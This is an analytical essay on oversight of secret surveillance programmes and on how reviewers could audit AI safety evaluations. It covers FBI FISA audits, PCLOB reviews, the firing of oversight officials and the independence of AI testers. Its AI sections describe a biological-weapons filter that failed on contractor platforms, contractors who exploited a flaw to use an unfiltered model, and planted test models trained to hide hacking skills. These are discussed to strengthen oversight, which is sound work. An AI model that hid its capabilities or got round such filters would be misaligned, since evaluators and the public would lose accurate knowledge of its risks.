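Several reforms took effect in July 2021. The field agent on the case now swears to the facts. Previously, a headquarters official did this, typically without knowing the case in depth. Agents identify each fact that needs support, for instance by numbering it, and supervisors must check each one against its supporting document. The FBI normally keeps the files electronically, so they are harder to lose when an agent moves to another office.

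The department's lawyers had already planned to stop telling field offices in advance which applications they would check. In May 2020 they also began "completeness reviews", which look for important facts that an application left out, and so address the main failure in the Page case most directly. From August 2020 to February 2021 they carried out eight of these reviews, covering 42 applications.

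The inspector general also recommended that the FBI consider having someone independent verify the Woods file before an application goes to the court. The FBI accepted all the recommendations, but in September 2021 it was still studying how to carry out this one.

### FBI searches that left no record

In 2024 Congress told the Justice Department's inspector general to review how the FBI searched Section 702 data for information about Americans. The inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) covers the year after the April 2024 reforms. The FBI appeared to have stopped the widespread improper searches of earlier years, and most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. The inspector general warned that one year was too short to show whether the improvement would last.

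This review was less thorough than the Woods audit because the inspector general's staff did not check individual searches. They relied instead on the department's National Security Division, which audits every search the FBI labels as concerning an American. The division's lawyers are the department's experts on the subject, but the review could not show whether their judgements were right.

Some searches also left no record for anyone to audit. The FBI's main Section 702 database had an "advanced filter" that let agents pick people from a list of those who had been in contact with a foreign target, then read their messages. According to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* (2026), which argues for a warrant requirement, the FBI did not treat this as a search and so did not log it. The National Security Division learned of the tool in August 2024, but the FBI kept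 using it until early 2025. The division told the court that it lacked the historical data to determine whether the searches had been lawful.

Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) cites an FBI letter reporting 7,413 searches, up from 5,518 a year earlier, but neither figure includes searches made with the filter. The Brennan Center, citing press reports, adds that after the department shut down this filter, the FBI kept using a similar one, which the surveillance court reportedly criticized in March 2026.

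Heavier oversight may also have a drawback. Several officials told the Justice Department's inspector general they worried that agents were not running searches they should, and could miss a threat as a result. The review found that searches had fallen steeply but did not establish why. For now, the FBI lets only lawyers approve searches concerning Americans. In February 2026, the inspector general still listed as open its recommendation that the FBI assess the risks before letting other supervisors approve these searches.

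### Tracing an AI evaluation to its records

An AI evaluation report also consists of factual claims that a reviewer can number and trace. If a developer reports that its model refused 98% of 2,000 requests for help with biological weapons, the reviewer should be able to trace each part of that claim to a record.

| Part of the claim | Record to check | What may be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Its model" | Model version and settings for each run | The developer tested an older version, or one with stronger filters |
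| "2,000 requests" | The exact prompts | Many were near-copies, or unusually easy to recognize as dangerous |
| "Refused" | Transcripts and scoring rules | The scorer counted partial help as a refusal |
| "98%" | Every run started, including excluded ones | The developer left out runs that went badly |

Excluded runs need particular care, because a developer can have honest reasons for leaving them out, such as a server failure. Suppose the developer started 2,300 runs, excluded 300 as technical failures, and reported 1,960 refusals in the remaining 2,000, a rate of 98%. If the transcripts show that the model refused in 150 of the excluded runs and gave dangerous help in the other 150, the real refusal rate is 2,110 out of 2,300, or about 92%, and the share of dangerous answers rises from 2% to about 8%.

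A reviewer with limited time should check every claim on which the conclusion depends and a random sample of the rest. If the report makes 300 factual claims and the conclusion depends on 30 of them, the reviewer could check those 30 and 59 of the others, chosen at random. If 5% of the others were wrong, the sample would have at least a 95% chance of including an error. The developer should hand over the records before it learns which claims the reviewer has chosen, so that nobody can improve the evidence for those claims.

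The reviewer also needs a complete list of runs to sample from. Anthropic missed a case in its own search for cybersecurity incidents because the search left out some transcripts. One way to check for missing runs is to compare the number of logged runs with an independent measure, such as the computing time the evaluation used.

Tracing claims to logs has the same limits as checking a Woods file. It can confirm that the model gave the recorded answers, but not that the test was hard enough, and it will not uncover a worrying experiment that the report never mentions. To find omissions, the reviewer should also pick experiments at random from the developer's records and check whether the report accounts for each one.

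Anthropic has tried to automate part of this work. For its August 2026 risk report, it gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the review took 24 minutes. The review called the section it covered largely faithful but one part "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism. Speed helps with so many records, but a Claude model is not an independent judge of Anthropic's claims about Claude, as the review acknowledged. An outside reviewer could use a similar tool to find passages worth checking by hand.

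### A filter that did not cover everyone

In the same risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in the automated filters it uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and around 133 million exchanges took place on them. Outside vendors vetted the people with access, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' checks could not have stopped someone who wanted to build a weapon.

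The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. An auditor could have read every entry in the filter's logs without noticing a problem, because the unfiltered exchanges had not been recorded. The department's audits had missed the FBI's filter tool in the same way.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message that people sent on the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to elicit harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen conversations from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

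That conclusion is plausible, but the sample only partly supports it. A sample of 30 of the 378 test conversations contained no misuse, which rules out, with 95% confidence, only a misuse rate above about 9%. Up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been real misuse disguised as testing, and staff could have settled the question by reading them all.

It is harder to tell how many harmful conversations the search missed among the 133 million exchanges. If one exchange in a million was harmful, a reviewer would have to read about three million chosen at random to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. A more practical test is to run the search on conversations already known to be harmful and count how many it flags.

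In its February 2026 risk report, published while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low without considering these platforms. It now rates the risk at that time as low, and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. A reviewer who traced every claim in the February report to its logs might well have missed the gap, because the filters could have worked perfectly wherever anyone had measured them.

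To check a safeguard's coverage, a reviewer needs a list of every route to the model, including the public app, employees' tools, contractors' platforms and cloud partners. The list should come from the systems that grant access, since the safety team may not know about all of them. The reviewer can then send a harmless test message through each route, using one the filter should block, and confirm that the attempt appears in the log. Sampling the routes would be a mistake, because a developer probably has only a few dozen and a single one can carry 133 million exchanges.

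This would not cover routes that people open without permission. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview without its biological-weapons filters.

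## Reviewing a secret programme as a whole

An auditor can confirm that every statement in a surveillance application is true without learning whether the surveillance achieved anything. No outside body studied that question in depth for seven years after the surveillance court first approved the bulk collection of telephone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, the "privacy board") did so in 2013 and concluded in January 2014 that the programme was unlawful and had done very little to prevent terrorism.

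### What single approvals miss

A judge who rules on one wiretap application decides whether it meets the statute. Suppose each lawful wiretap has a one-in-ten chance of producing useful intelligence, and the court approves 200. About 20 should be useful. If only two are, agents are probably choosing their targets badly, but a judge couldn't see this from any single application because the results arrive after the judge has signed.

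When a programme comes up for renewal every 90 days, each judge can see that colleagues approved the last order, so the easiest course is to check only whether anything has changed. Former surveillance court judges told the privacy board, PCLOB, that they were comfortable hearing only from the government about individual targets, but that opposing views would have greatly helped them with new programmes, according to its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

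The board's remit is broader than a court's. It reviews the executive branch's counterterrorism work and asks whether officials have balanced the need for each measure against privacy and civil liberties, so it can conclude that a lawful programme is a bad idea. It can also hold public hearings and choose its own subjects without waiting for someone to file a case, but it can only advise, whereas a court can issue binding orders.

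The board had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, so it could not have examined the telephone programme for much of its life. Its chairman, David Medine, took office on 29 May 2013, a week before newspapers published the first of Edward Snowden's leaks.

### The 2014 study of telephone records

A week after the first story appeared, thirteen senators asked the board to investigate. It finished the telephone study in about seven months, with one full-time member, four part-time members and two permanent staff. The intelligence agencies gave it classified briefings, court opinions and inspector general reports, and the NSA demonstrated the system. The board let the agencies check its draft account of the facts about the programme's effectiveness, but not its conclusions. It reports that the classification review did not affect its analysis.

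After the leaks, the agencies had compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism cases in which Section 215 or Section 702 had "contributed to a success story". Twelve involved the telephone records, and for each one the board asked what the records had added and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting particular people's records. It sorted the cases by the kind of help involved, using seven overlapping categories.

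| Kind of help | Cases | What the board found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US link | 5 | Saved effort, but involved no threat to the United States |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects | 7 | Nearly always duplicated what the FBI had found by other means |
| Ranking urgent leads | 4 | Did not help disrupt an attack |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 | The man had sent money abroad and was not planning an attack |
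| Revealing that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 | |
| Discovering a plot | 0 | |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 | |

Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA had discovered the plot by reading emails that Najibullah Zazi sent to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The telephone records later supplied a previously unknown number for one of Zazi's accomplices, but the FBI already knew about the accomplice and did not arrest him until months after the plot had collapsed.

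The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between his phone and a number in Somalia that it was tracking. The FBI reopened an old investigation, and in 2013 a court convicted him and three others of funding the militant group al-Shabaab. The board thought the FBI might have found him anyway, because his number had come up in other open investigations. It conceded that conventional methods might have taken longer or missed the link.

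The board concluded that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. This finding is more convincing because the agencies had chosen the cases themselves, so the list should have shown the programme at its best. The method's weakness is that nobody can be sure what investigators would have found without the records.

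### The split on legality and the recommendations

By three votes to two, the board found that Section 215 did not authorize the programme. PCLOB gave four reasons:

1. The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
2. Nearly everyone's records could be "relevant" only if the word had no real limit.
3. The companies had to supply new records every day, while the statute covered records they already held.
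4. The statute let the FBI obtain records, not the NSA.

The majority also found that the programme violated a separate law that bars telephone companies from sharing customer records. It rejected the argument that Congress had approved the programme by renewing Section 215, reasoning that a renewal cannot change a statute's plain meaning.

The first of the board's twelve recommendations was to end the programme and delete the records. It recommended that, until then, the government keep records for three years instead of five, show the court after each search why analysts had suspected the number, and follow a suspect's contacts for two "hops" instead of three. If every telephone had been in touch with 100 others and no contacts overlapped, two hops would reach about 10,000 numbers and three about a million.

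The other recommendations mostly concerned the surveillance court and openness. The board proposed a panel of outside lawyers to argue before the court, more appeals, technical advisers and the release of significant opinions.

### The dissents

Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook supported recommendations 2 to 11 but opposed ending the programme. Both considered the government's reading of Section 215 reasonable and noted that more than a dozen judges had accepted it. Brand added that courts, which hear full arguments from both sides, were better placed than the board to settle the question. Both also worried that condemning a programme years after courts had approved it would make intelligence officers too cautious.

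Brand argued that the board was judging the value of a precaution by the wrong standard. In her view, the programme's main benefit was that analysts could search the records immediately in an emergency, which might not happen until the next large plot. She cited evidence that the records could have helped prevent the attacks of September 2001. One of the hijackers had telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego before the attacks.

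The majority answered that the NSA already knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked telephone companies for its calls without collecting everyone else's. It also compared Brand's argument to keeping a burglar alarm that has never gone off. The programme had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the failed car bomb in Times Square. Given these failures and the lack of successes, the programme's defenders should have to show that it was useful, even though three failures do not prove it was useless.

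Cook thought the majority undervalued "peace of mind" and the ability to confirm other intelligence. She also argued that they exaggerated the intrusion, since the records carried no names and humans looked at less than 0.0001% of people's information. But she agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy. The members therefore disagreed less about the programme's value than about its legality. Cook wanted the agencies to develop ways of measuring what their programmes achieve, and the whole board recommended this later that year.

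### The 2014 study of Section 702

PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (July 2014) was much more favourable. All five members agreed that Congress had clearly authorized the core of the programme, and that it was constitutional and valuable. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information from it.

Surveillance under Section 702 produced the emails that exposed Zazi and led to the discovery of Khalid Ouazzani, a man in Kansas City whose associates had considered bombing the New York Stock Exchange. In both cases the telephone records only added details afterwards, so the board could compare the two programmes on the same investigations.

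The verdicts differed mainly because Section 702 targeted particular foreigners about whom the government already knew something. PCLOB was not surprised that this produced useful intelligence. The text of Section 702 also described the basic programme, whereas nobody could have guessed from Section 215 that the government was collecting most Americans' telephone records.

The board reported a compliance incident rate well below 1% and no evidence of intentional abuse. The government calculated the rate by dividing known incidents by the average number of email addresses, telephone numbers and similar identifiers it was monitoring, so the rate did not reflect how serious the incidents were. Most were minor, such as late notices, but in one case checks for signs that a target had entered the United States were incomplete, or missing for some targets, for more than a year.

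The members disagreed about searches for Americans' communications. Medine and Patricia Wald wanted the court to approve each search term that identified an American, with exceptions for emergencies. Brand and Cook thought searching data the FBI already held was not very intrusive, and preferred approval by supervisors and senior Justice Department officials. As a compromise, the board recommended that the NSA and CIA record facts justifying each search, and that the FBI's rules describe its actual practice more clearly and limit some uses of the data. It also recommended giving the court random samples of targeting decisions and of the NSA's and CIA's search terms.

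The board was too accepting on at least one point. It described the NSA's collection of messages that merely mentioned a target as "largely an inevitable byproduct" of collecting the target's own messages, and recommended further study. The NSA stopped this collection less than three years later, after reporting improper searches to the court.

### The 2023 study of Section 702

The board published its next full report on Section 702 nine years later, in September 2023. According to Baker's *A Look at the PCLOB Report on Section 702* (2023), the board's members unanimously favoured renewing the law, but their three separate opinions ran to nearly 300 pages. The report concluded that "the United States is safer with the Section 702 program than without it" (quoted in IAPP, *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks*).

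The board was much more critical of searches for Americans' data. EPIC (2023) highlighted the finding that improper searches related to civil unrest "numbered in the tens of thousands" between November 2020 and December 2021. According to the Brennan Center, the board also wrote that the FBI had "struggled" to give examples of searches for Americans that had been uniquely valuable in criminal investigations. The board judged these searches separately from the rest of the programme, which kept Section 702's successes against foreign targets from justifying a practice that had contributed little to them.

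*PCLOB's Split on FISA Section 702, Explained* (Marquis, 2023) reports that a majority of the board recommended requiring the government to get the FISA court's approval before seeing the results of a search for information about an American. The members divided along party lines, with the Democrats in favour, according to The Record's *Privacy watchdog chair Sharon Bradford Franklin on the fraught surveillance renewal debate*. Franklin, the chair, wanted to go further and require a warrant, CyberScoop reported.

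The different findings in 2014 and 2023 show how quickly a programme review can go out of date. In 2014 the board had seen no sign that officials were misusing Section 702 data, but by 2018 the surveillance court had learned of serious misuse by the FBI.

### Which recommendations took effect

Some changes came before the board published its telephone report on 23 January 2014. The board had given the White House near-final drafts and met President Obama on 8 January. On 17 January, Obama cut the number of hops to two and said that analysts would need the court's approval before searching a number, except in emergencies. The board had asked only for the court to review decisions to search after they were made.

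Congress took about 16 months to end bulk collection, through the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, and the NSA stopped it at the end of that November. The Act also created the amici and the duty to publish significant opinions, both of which resemble the board's proposals. The Hill's *Privacy board gives high marks to spying reforms* reported that by February 2016 the government or Congress had fully carried out 13 of the 22 recommendations in the two 2014 reports and was working on the other nine.

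The proposal to require court approval of searches for Americans' communications has done worse. Two board members supported it in 2014 and a majority did in 2023, but the 2024 reforms left it out. In June 2026 the FBI could still read Americans' side of communications collected under Section 702 without a warrant, according to a post in Techdirt's *section 702* archive. The board also recommended in 2023 that Congress make the random samples for the court a legal requirement, according to Roll Call's *Privacy board recommends changes to Section 702 surveillance authority* (2023). In late November 2026 Congress was again considering whether to renew Section 702, according to Rijo's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (2026). By then the dismissals of January 2025 had left the board with too few members to do business.

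### The board's influence compared with the leaks and the courts

Bulk collection ended for several reasons, and the board would probably not have started the process on its own. Its members had made Section 702 a priority before the leaks, and they took up the telephone programme after senators read about it in the press. The leaks also gave the ACLU grounds to sue. The appeals court ruled against the programme in May 2015, when Section 215 was about to expire and Congress faced a deadline.

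The board's main contribution was evidence about whether the programme was useful. The appeals court could decide whether the statute allowed the programme, but Congress could have responded by changing the statute, and members who believed that bulk collection stopped attacks would have had good reason to do so. The board had examined the classified cases and found no such benefit, which made the argument for changing the statute much harder to sustain. It is impossible to say how many votes this changed.

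The successful recommendations and the failed one suggest that the board has the most influence when other pressures favour the same change. In 2015, a public scandal, a court ruling and an expiring law all added to the pressure for change. In 2024, a law was again about to expire, but the board was split along party lines and intelligence officials strongly opposed a warrant requirement.

### Programme-level questions for classified AI testing

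Executive Order 14409 sets up reviews of individual models but does not require anyone to study whether the reviews work. A body with access to the whole programme could answer four questions, most of them similar to the ones the privacy board asked.

The reviewer should check whether the government's testing finds dangers that developers missed. Officials could truthfully announce that they found 40 problems in a year even if developers already knew about 35 of them. Before government testing starts, each developer should therefore deposit a sealed, dated list of the problems it has found and the tests it still plans to run. The reviewer could then judge whether the developer already knew about each problem the government found, would probably have found it before release, or would have missed it.

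Testers can err by clearing a dangerous model or by restricting a safe one. Suppose that over five years they examine 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. If they catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones, they will restrict eight dangerous models and nine safe ones, and clear two dangerous ones. More than half of their restrictions would be mistakes, even though each might look prudent on its own.

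Ordinary experience would reveal these errors slowly. A dangerous model that the testers clear may eventually cause an incident, but restricting a safe model prevents the use that would show it is safe. The reviewer could find errors sooner by planting models with known abilities among the real ones, such as an older model trained to hide its hacking skill. But even if the testers caught all ten planted models, their true miss rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

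Reviewers can also use planted models to test Brand's argument about precautions. Supporters of AI testing can reasonably argue that it might prevent a rare disaster even if it has not yet prevented one. Planted models let reviewers check whether the testing works without waiting for a real danger.

Reviewers should measure delay by the number of days a review adds to a release, which can be fewer than the review takes. A 30-day review adds little delay if the developer needed those 30 days to finish its product. OpenAI said it had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, so the 13 days between its limited and broad releases are a reasonable first estimate of the delay. Reviewers should also count what users lost in that time and what defenders gained, including the flaws that trusted partners fixed before the model was widely available.

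**Does early access favour some firms?** The order mentions rural hospitals and community banks as possible users, but large companies may find it easier to get access. The reviewer should compare everyone who asked for access with everyone who received it, because a list of accepted partners would not show who was turned away. The reviewer should also check whether officials review one developer's models more slowly than another's. With perhaps 20 models a year, a difference in average review times could easily be due to chance, so the reviewer would also need to read the reasons for each delay.

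| Question | Records the reviewer needs |
| --- | --- |
| Missed dangers | Developers' sealed findings and test plans; dated government findings; the fixes that followed |
| Errors | Every decision, with its reasons and stated confidence; results on planted models; later incidents and retests |
| Delays | Release dates planned before submission; dates of submission, requests for information and decisions; flaws fixed in the meantime |
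| Favouritism | All requests for access, including refused ones; selection criteria; review times by developer; officials' contacts with companies |

Officials would have to start keeping these records with the first model, because a developer that has seen a review's results cannot reconstruct an honest list of what it knew beforehand. The Justice Department had a similar problem with the FBI's unlogged filter searches. Several offices reportedly share the AI reviews, so one of them should be responsible for keeping a complete set of records.

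## Keeping reviewers independent

A body that studies a whole programme can embarrass the officials who run it, so those officials have a motive to control the body. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the privacy board's Democratic members and about 17 inspectors general. He could not have dismissed the surveillance court's judges, because only Congress can remove a federal judge. The people who review AI models for the US government have even less protection than the officials he removed.

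### Six means of control

Someone can try to influence a closed reviewer through appointment, removal, pay, staffing, security clearance or access to records. The table compares the legal position of three kinds of US reviewer.

| | Surveillance court judges | Inspectors general of large departments | Privacy board members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment | Chief Justice alone, from sitting judges | President, with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent; at most three from one party |
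| Term | Up to seven years, not renewable | No fixed term | Six years, plus up to one more while awaiting a successor |
| Removal | Impeachment by Congress | President, after 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed reasons | No rule in the statute; in dispute |
| Pay | Congress cannot cut it | Fixed by law, no bonuses | Fixed by law; daily rate for part-time members |
| Staff | Own lawyers | Own investigators and lawyers | Own staff, hired under the chair |
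| Clearance | Comes with the office, but staff need one | Executive branch decides | Executive branch decides |
| Access | What the government files, plus answers to questions | Right to the agency's records, with some national-security exceptions | Right to agencies' records |

The judges are the hardest to dismiss, but they can know less about a programme than an inspector general who can read the files, as the telephone-records case showed. The Chief Justice also picks all 11 of them without anyone else's approval, so a Chief Justice with strong views on surveillance could shape the court for years.

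Withholding security clearances can stop a review without anyone losing a job. In 2006 the Justice Department's ethics office wanted to examine how department lawyers had handled the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. President Bush refused its investigators clearance for the programme, so the office closed the inquiry and reopened it only when the clearances were granted the following year.

A president can also disable a board by leaving its seats empty. At one point before 2012, the privacy board had no members. President Obama nominated two people, but the Senate did not act. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that two members would not have been enough for a quorum. In 2017, departures left the board with one member, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017), and it could not do business until new members arrived.

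### The dismissals at the privacy board

On 21 January 2025 a White House personnel official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* recounts that both refused and that Trump, who had nominated them in his first term, dismissed them. He also removed the third Democrat, the chair Sharon Bradford Franklin, whose departure was already planned, according to The Record. That left only Beth Williams, a part-time Republican member, so the board no longer had the three members it needs for a quorum.

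LeBlanc and Felten sued in February. They alleged that the only purpose of the dismissals was "to deny the Board a quorum" and keep Congress and the public uninformed. A White House spokesman said the Constitution let the president remove "personnel who exercise his executive authority".

The board's statute has no rule on removal, so the two sides first argued about what Congress meant. LeBlanc and Felten pointed out that Congress had given members fixed, staggered terms and deleted an earlier provision that they served at the president's "pleasure" (MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025)). The Justice Department replied that the statute did not clearly protect members from removal, and that Congress was unlikely to have added such protection when it rewrote the law in 2007 (MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not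 grant PCLOB members removal* (2025)).

The case went to Reggie Walton, who had restricted the NSA's use of telephone records in 2009 as a surveillance court judge. In his *Memorandum Opinion* of 21 May 2025, he described the board as "an independent, nonpartisan board of experts". He held that the statute implied protection from removal without cause and reinstated both men. The board nominally had a quorum again for almost six weeks.

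On 1 July, three judges of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended Walton's order. They thought the government would probably win, because a president can normally fire senior presidential appointees without cause unless a statute clearly says otherwise. The full court declined to rehear the question. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

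### The effect of *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president on 29 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove its members.

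The privacy board does none of those things. It can only investigate and advise, so LeBlanc and Felten can reasonably argue that *Slaughter* does not cover them. But Roberts named few exceptions. He accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). He also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" but may not "foist those agencies upon the President", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. The privacy board advises both Congress and the president, so either side can use that passage.

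The appeals court may never reach this question. If it decides that the statute gives members no protection, as its three judges thought likely in 2025, the government wins without relying on *Slaughter*. The appeal seems to have been undecided in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to protect the board. No ruling was known as of early December.

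Even if LeBlanc and Felten won completely, the board would no longer regain its quorum. Walton's order recognized that LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but Felten could stay until January 2026 at the latest. With LeBlanc back, the board would have two members and would still need the president to nominate a third. By delaying the case for 18 months, the courts have in practice given the president most of what he would have gained by winning.

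### What the board can do in December 2026

The board's website still listed Williams as its only member in mid-November. She can make statements in her own name but cannot issue reports or guidance on the board's behalf, LeBlanc told Hendrix. The board also cannot open or close projects. Its staff can continue work the members approved earlier and publish it under a policy the full board adopted in October 2024.

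In April 2026, shortly before Congress was due to decide whether to renew Section 702, the staff used that policy to publish a report on the law. The report found that the programme was still very valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance. It also warned that the FBI might miss threats because agents were running too few searches for information about Americans. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", and that an ACLU lawyer described it as the product of a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns.

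The warning about missed threats had some basis, since the Justice Department's inspector general had recorded the same worry in 2025. But in 2014 and 2023 the board's members published their disagreements, so readers could test the majority's reasoning against a colleague's objections, which they can't do when the board has only one member. Williams also published an article urging Congress to renew Section 702.

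The staff can still criticize an agency. A later report on how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats, listed in PCLOB's *Events and Press*, found that the process "lacks rigor and clarity" and does little to direct resources. This work is useful, but criticizing the FBI's planning is easier than telling the president that a surveillance power he wants is unlawful.

### The dismissal of inspectors general

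On 24 January 2025 the White House emailed about 17 inspectors general to dismiss them immediately, citing changed priorities. Michael Horowitz, whose office had audited the FBI's surveillance applications, kept his post at the Justice Department. A president can legally remove an inspector general for almost any reason, but Trump had not given Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed, case-specific explanation that the law requires beforehand.

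Eight of those dismissed sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could give the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

The 30-day notice period would have given an inspector general time to finish a report and Congress time to ask why the president wanted that person gone. The ruling leaves future presidents little reason to give that notice. Congress could try to fix this by delaying any dismissal until 30 days after it receives the explanation. A president's lawyers would probably cite *Slaughter* against even that short delay, though the Supreme Court has not decided whether such a rule is constitutional.

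### The case for and against presidential control

The case for presidential control starts with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive power" to a single president. On this view, officials who use that power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters, and an official the president cannot remove would answer to neither. Roberts also relied on history, including the First Congress's 1789 debates about the first executive departments.

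The argument has some force for closed reviewers because voters cannot see how a secret panel reaches its decisions. If the panel blocked a useful AI model for bad reasons, voters could at least blame a president who had the power to dismiss its members.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution contains no general rule on removal and that the delegates who wrote it never debated one. According to the Congressional Research Service, she thought the majority had overlooked early writers who disagreed with it, and noted that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt if the principle was as clear as the majority claimed. On the same day, the Court had upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition".

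There is also a practical objection to letting the president remove members of oversight bodies. The president is responsible for the intelligence agencies that the privacy board reviews, so he could end a review of his own administration by removing the board's members. Voters could punish him for that only if they knew what the review would have found, and they usually would not know if the programme was classified. Presidential control is therefore easier to defend for an agency that makes decisions than for one that reviews them.

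### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

Executive Order 14409 gives AI reviewers no fixed terms and no protection from dismissal. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads the order's ambiguous wording as letting the NSA director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it.

Liu objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and authority to catch a mistake. Suppose the NSA decides that a model is covered if it takes over a test network in five of ten attempts. A model succeeds four times, but two of its failures happen because the test software crashes. The NSA would have to notice that its own test had failed. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they may see only the final score.

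The NSA also has a stake in the result because it breaks into foreign networks as well as helping to defend American ones. A widely available model that finds software flaws could lead companies to repair flaws the NSA is using. No public evidence shows that this conflict has influenced a decision, but outsiders would have no way to detect such influence.

The arrangement has advantages too. The NSA probably knows more than any other agency about what a skilled attacker can do, and a single office can work faster within the order's 30-day limit. Splitting the jobs would be worthwhile mainly if the second office could rerun the tests.

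### Changes of leadership at CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, changed leaders twice between April and July 2026. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over, according to an August letter by Representative Khanna for the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who directs CAISI's parent agency, then became acting head.

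Khanna belongs to the opposition party and relied on press reports. He wrote that many people attributed Burns's removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His letter calls Fall's departure a resignation but later cites reports that the White House had ousted him, so the reason he left is unclear.

Officials could fairly have worried about Burns, since CAISI tests Anthropic's models and a recent Anthropic employee may favour the company or own shares in it. The usual remedy is to make the person sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer. Removing the head of a testing unit after four days also gives the next head a reason to avoid findings that might annoy the government.

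### Auditors who depend on their clients

The six companies that agreed under the White House accord to hire private outside auditors will choose and pay those auditors themselves. An auditor that criticizes a client may lose its next contract, and each client matters a great deal because there are so few potential clients.

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client immediately from 10% to 50%, it costs the auditor an expected $4 million (40% of $10 million). Even an honest auditor may then resolve each doubtful point in the client's favour.

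A company can also punish a reviewer, even an unpaid one, by ending its access. Anthropic has so far tolerated METR's harsh criticism of its evidence, but METR's overall verdicts have been favourable.

### Research centres as assessors

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the government's evaluation standards. These non-profit or university-run laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term work for federal agencies. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assessed. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use.

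Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Time is the harder constraint, because an assessor who needed ten days to check a test would use up a third of the 30-day review.

The centres would also be more independent of the developers than of the government. The NSA sponsors one of the centres Liu suggests, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre would be checking the work of the agency that funds it. A centre sponsored mainly by another department would be a better choice, and it should be able to send its report to Congress without the NSA's approval.

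### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

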